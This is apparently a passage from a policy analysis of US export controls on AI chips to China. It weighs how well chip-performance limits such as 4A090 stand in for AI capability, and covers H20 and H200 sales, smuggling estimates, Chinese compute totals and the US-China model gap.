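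The Chinese government caused much of the delay. In July 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first H200s reached ByteDance and Tencent in August, after Beijing began granting import licences case by case.

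Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it had stopped shipping them but gave no reason. Earlier that month, Reuters had reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing was withholding approval for large-scale imports, and that several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

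These figures are hard to reconcile. If the quarter's sales had included all 600,000 chips, Nvidia would have charged about $4,000 for each, a small fraction of the H200's usual price. Either most of the stored chips were not yet in Nvidia's sales figures or the estimate is too high. Hong Kong counts as part of China under the EAR, so any chips stored there have already reached China under those rules, even though the mainland companies are still waiting for them.

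## How well chip performance stands in for AI capability

4A090 limits the speed of chips, but BIS is concerned with what the Chinese military and security services could do with AI. Chip speed is therefore a capability proxy, a measurable quantity that a rule uses in place of the capability itself. BIS reasons that limits on chips reduce the computing power a developer can gather, that less computing power means weaker models or less use of them, and that this limits what the military can do with AI. Each of these steps can fail even if the others hold.

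*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for regulating computing power instead of data, algorithms or finished models. Large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Governments can withhold chips, while a trained model is a file that people can copy. Officials can also count operations.

But Ansari also points out that 3A090 and 4A090 depend on people to check who uses a machine after its sale and notice if it goes on to another country. They also depend on people to keep restricted buyers from renting the same computing power or combining many weaker chips.

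### Measuring chips, systems and models

Other US export rules have measured whole systems, and one measured the computing used to train a model.

| Measure | What it counts | Limit | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4A090 | Any one chip in the machine | The 3A090 limits | A single server, before export | The buyer's total, and memory |
| 4A003 | 64-bit arithmetic of the whole computer | 70 weighted teraflops | Machines for scientific simulation | Most AI arithmetic |
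| Supercomputer definition (2022) | Arithmetic within one space | 100 petaflops at 64 bits in 41,600 cubic feet | Large, dense systems built from any chips | Smaller or more spread-out systems |
| Data-centre threshold (2026) | Computing power provided to Chinese and certain other companies | 12,000,000 aggregate TPP | Large rented clusters | How long the chips run |
| 4E091 (rescinded) | Operations used to train a model | 10^26 operations | The largest training runs, on any hardware | Efficient training and published models |

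The advantage of 4A090 is that an exporter can apply it from a data sheet, without knowing what else the customer owns. But it applies equally to a university's only H100 server and an AI company's thousandth, and it does not cover chips just below the limit, however many there are.

4A003 measures performance at 64-bit precision. Physicists need that precision for simulations in which small rounding errors build up, but AI developers mostly do not. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 102 Nvidia chips released from the mid-2000s to 2025, 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, while 64-bit speed took between 2.05 and 3.79 years to double. Nvidia's B300, released in 2025, does just over one trillion 64-bit operations a second, compared with 34 trillion for the H100. An eight-chip B300 server therefore falls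 well below the 4A003 limit that an H100 server exceeds, even though the B300 server is much better for AI.

The supercomputer definition has the same bias towards scientific computing, although it also has an alternative limit of 200 petaflops at 32 bits. The computing power must fit within 41,600 cubic feet, the volume of a room 64 by 65 feet with a 10-foot ceiling. About 2,940 H100s in that room would reach the 64-bit limit, but the same chips spread through a larger building might not count.

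The 2026 data-centre threshold counts AI arithmetic and adds linked sites together, so the size of the room no longer matters. It is also much lower, at 758 H100s. However, it measures computing speed but not how long the chips are used, so a customer with 757 H100s for a year can do more arithmetic than one with 7,570 for a month. The control also leaves out chips below the 3A090 limits, so a data centre buying only H20s would not trigger it, regardless of the number.

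4E091 came closest to measuring the model itself, but BIS never enforced it. It covered the unpublished weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of models trained with at least 10^26 operations. At 40 per cent of their peak 16-bit speed, 30,000 H100s would need a little over three months to perform that many operations, and 758 H100s, the data-centre threshold, would need more than ten years.

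Officials would have had to rely on the developer's own count of training operations for 4E091 because, as Ansari notes, the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all lack an independent technical way to check one. This count is also an imperfect guide to a model's quality. For example, a developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers and get a better result than the small model's own training total suggests.

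### Lessons of the A800, H800 and H20

Nvidia made the H800 pass the 2022 chip test the same way it did the A800, by slowing the chip's links to other chips and leaving its AI computing speed almost unchanged. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before BIS closed this loophole in October 2023.

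The 2022 rule restricted the speed of the links between chips. Slower links make training less efficient, but programmers can recover some of the loss. According to Del Sozzo and colleagues, the Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800s for its models and reorganised the work among them to compensate for the slower links.

With the H20, Nvidia instead cut arithmetic speed to about 15 per cent of the H100's and kept the fast links. The H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory with a bandwidth of about 4,000 GB/s, compared with 80 gigabytes and 3,350 GB/s for the usual H100. When a model writes an answer, the chip repeatedly reads the model's weights from memory and does little arithmetic on each one, so memory bandwidth often limits its speed. ChinaTalk describes the H20 as arguably more powerful than the H100 for this work, although its TPP is less than a sixth as high.

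In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell H20s to China. Nvidia disclosed that the requirement also covered any other chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government had in effect conceded that the 3A090 limits missed something important. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers had bought about 1.5 million H20s by then. The January 2026 licensing policy also takes memory bandwidth into account, but 4A090 still does not. The H100 and H200 have the same TPP, even though the H200's memory bandwidth is over 40 per cent higher.

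Developers could also train models on the H20. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) examined Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024. Tencent stated in its documentation that it had used H20s. The model matched or beat leading open models of the time, including Meta's Llama 3.1, on several tests. Gupta and colleagues concluded that better software can overcome a control based on hardware thresholds.

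Their evidence shows that a capable developer could train a competitive model on permitted chips, but it doesn't show that the control had no effect on Tencent. They put the H20's performance at three-quarters of the H100's, but by Nvidia's 8-bit figures a developer needs nearly seven H20s to match one H100. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the B300 offered 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20. Against the H200, the ratio was 2.57.

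### How much computing power China has

ChinaTalk added up the computing power available to Chinese companies from four sources. It measured each chip in H100-equivalents, dividing the chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100. By this measure, the 1.5 million H20s count as 224,000 H100s.

| Source | Estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
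| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| **Total** | **2.8 million** | **1.8 to 4.8 million** |

A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on the work that Chinese companies need their chips to do, also came to about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but both estimates involve a lot of guesswork.

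The largest source is chip rental, which 4A090 did not restrict until BIS added the data-centre control in November 2026. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use rented chips for large-scale training, because of the delay in sending data to and from China. This objection seems weak, since the training chips are all in the same data centre. As one reader replied, Chinese restrictions on sending user data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

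Smuggling is harder to measure. *Geopolitics of AI*, a collection of work by the research group Epoch AI, gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Even by ChinaTalk's lower figure, China obtained about as much foreign computing power illegally as legally.

In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro, including an executive, with conspiring to smuggle servers containing Nvidia chips to China. These were complete machines of the kind 4A090 covers. ChinaTalk valued the alleged scheme at $2.6 billion and, based on this news alone, raised its median estimate for smuggling in 2025 from 240,000 H100-equivalents to 312,000.

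The charges suggest that the classification of the servers was clear enough and that the difficulty was enforcement. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes BIS as short of money and modern technology for this work. The Trump administration has asked for $450 million for BIS in the 2027 financial year, but Avellar and Grunewald do not expect that to close the gap.

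Defenders of the controls can still point out that the United States has far more total computing power than China. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including Chinese-made chips. It also estimates that OpenAI alone had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, more than half of ChinaTalk's total for all of China.

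Critics reply that Chinese manufacturers will replace the missing chips. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, calculated that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC could make millions of dies a month for Huawei's Ascend accelerators with 20,000 wafers, less than half of its advanced capacity at the end of 2025. But an accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI considers memory Huawei's main constraint for now. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 without foreign memory.

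Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a large data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Ascend chips and has a capacity of about 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is only 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. The gap favours the defenders, but it supports the controls on memory and chipmaking equipment more than it supports 4A090, because a Chinese company would have much less need for an American server if Huawei could make enough accelerators.

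H200 sales could change the totals quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, warned that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. BIS had licensed only 879,868 chips by May 2026. If all of them were H200s and reached their buyers, they would add almost a third to ChinaTalk's total.

### Whether less computing power means weaker models

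Chinese models have stayed closer in capability to American ones than the difference in hardware would suggest. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index and finds that Chinese models have trailed the best US models by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the gap has "closed almost completely", and Caixin Global (2026) gives the report's figure for the gap as 2.7 per cent.

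The two findings are compatible, because a small difference in scores can take months to make up. On Epoch AI's index, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a seven-month lag equals about eight points.

Critics have a good argument against using chip performance as a stand-in for AI capability. The United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022, but its best models are only about seven months ahead. If computing power determined the quality of a country's best model, the lead should be larger. Developers can also learn from published research and from each other's models, neither of which 4A090 restricts.

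However, the gap between US and Chinese models doesn't show how well China would have done without the controls. The controls also take time to have an effect. DeepSeek's H800s were legal when Nvidia sold them, so its early success is better evidence against the 2022 limits than against the stricter ones that followed.

Chinese developers have complained about shortages. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) described Chinese technology leaders lowering expectations in January 2026. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security, another US think tank, told TIME that access to chips had been "the primary constraint on China's AI progress". Companies that want permission to import chips have a reason to stress the shortage, but their statements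 are consistent with the estimates of total computing power.

Chinese developers can also train on Chinese chips at extra cost, according to Epoch AI, which expects them to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years because the software for Chinese ones is unstable and poorly documented. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Cunningham examines this claim, among others, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*.

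Overall, the evidence suggests that the controls have limited the quality of Chinese companies' best models less than the amount of AI work those companies can do. A company short of chips can put most of them into one important training run, but it then has fewer left for experiments and for serving customers.

### Whether weaker models mean less military use

The link between a model's capability and its military usefulness has the least public evidence. BIS says that advanced models can improve the design and use of weapons, which is plausible, but neither TPP nor a general test score measures how useful a model is to a military.

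Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. A server with eight H20s, which falls outside 4A090, has 768 gigabytes of memory. At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, it can hold a model with 600 billion parameters and have memory left over for running it. A military that wants to use an existing model for planning or intelligence analysis may therefore need only a few machines, which could use Chinese chips or older American ones.

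Chip performance is a better proxy for AI capability in military projects that need a lot of computing, such as training a specialised model from scratch or running thousands of copies of a model simultaneously. A national chip shortage makes those projects more expensive. But a government can give its military priority, and commercial users would then bear most of the shortage.

### Why a fixed limit ages

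The main limit for 4A090.a has not changed since 2023, but chips have improved a great deal. Nvidia's best chip of 2020, the A100, is only just above the limit, while the B300's TPP is nearly 12 times the limit. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that no Nvidia data-centre chip released before 2019 is subject to the rules, but most of those released since 2020 are. The entry therefore covers a growing share of what manufacturers sell.

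They also compared the highest TPP available in the United States with the highest that Nvidia could export. The B300 had 23.6 times the TPP of the H20. When the US government agreed to H200 sales, the gap fell to 3.54 times, the same as it would have been under the 2022 rule. These are theoretical peaks, and part of the difference comes from the B300's very fast 4-bit arithmetic. At 8 bits, the B300's TPP is about 36,000, or about 15 times that of the H20.

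Meanwhile, developers learn to get the same results with less computing. If the computing needed for a particular capability halves every year, a model that takes 8,000 H20s to train this year would take 1,000 in three years, with no change in the chips or the rule. A fixed limit can therefore cover more products each year and still become less effective at preventing any particular capability.

4A090 may still help preserve a US lead. The most advanced developers keep using more computing power, and Ansari cites an estimate that the amount used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. A company confined to H20s would fall further behind them in hardware even as its own models improved. Whether 4A090 is becoming less effective depends on whether BIS wants to keep China from reaching a certain level of AI or to keep it behind the United States.

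Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that a lead based on export controls will last. They cite Britain's restrictions on exporting textile machinery during the Industrial Revolution, which failed to stop the technology from spreading to the United States and continental Europe. Epoch AI's forecast for Huawei suggests that the gap in chips will persist until at least 2028, but a gap that lasts two more years would not contradict the historical argument.

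BIS could raise the limit as chips improve, but that would remove older accelerators from control while they were still useful for AI. So far it has kept the classification limits unchanged and eased its licensing policy instead. The TPP ceiling for case-by-case review of sales to China is more than four times the 4A090.a limit.

The new data-centre threshold will become outdated in the same way. A customer needs 95 H100 servers to exceed it, but only 27 servers with eight B300s each.
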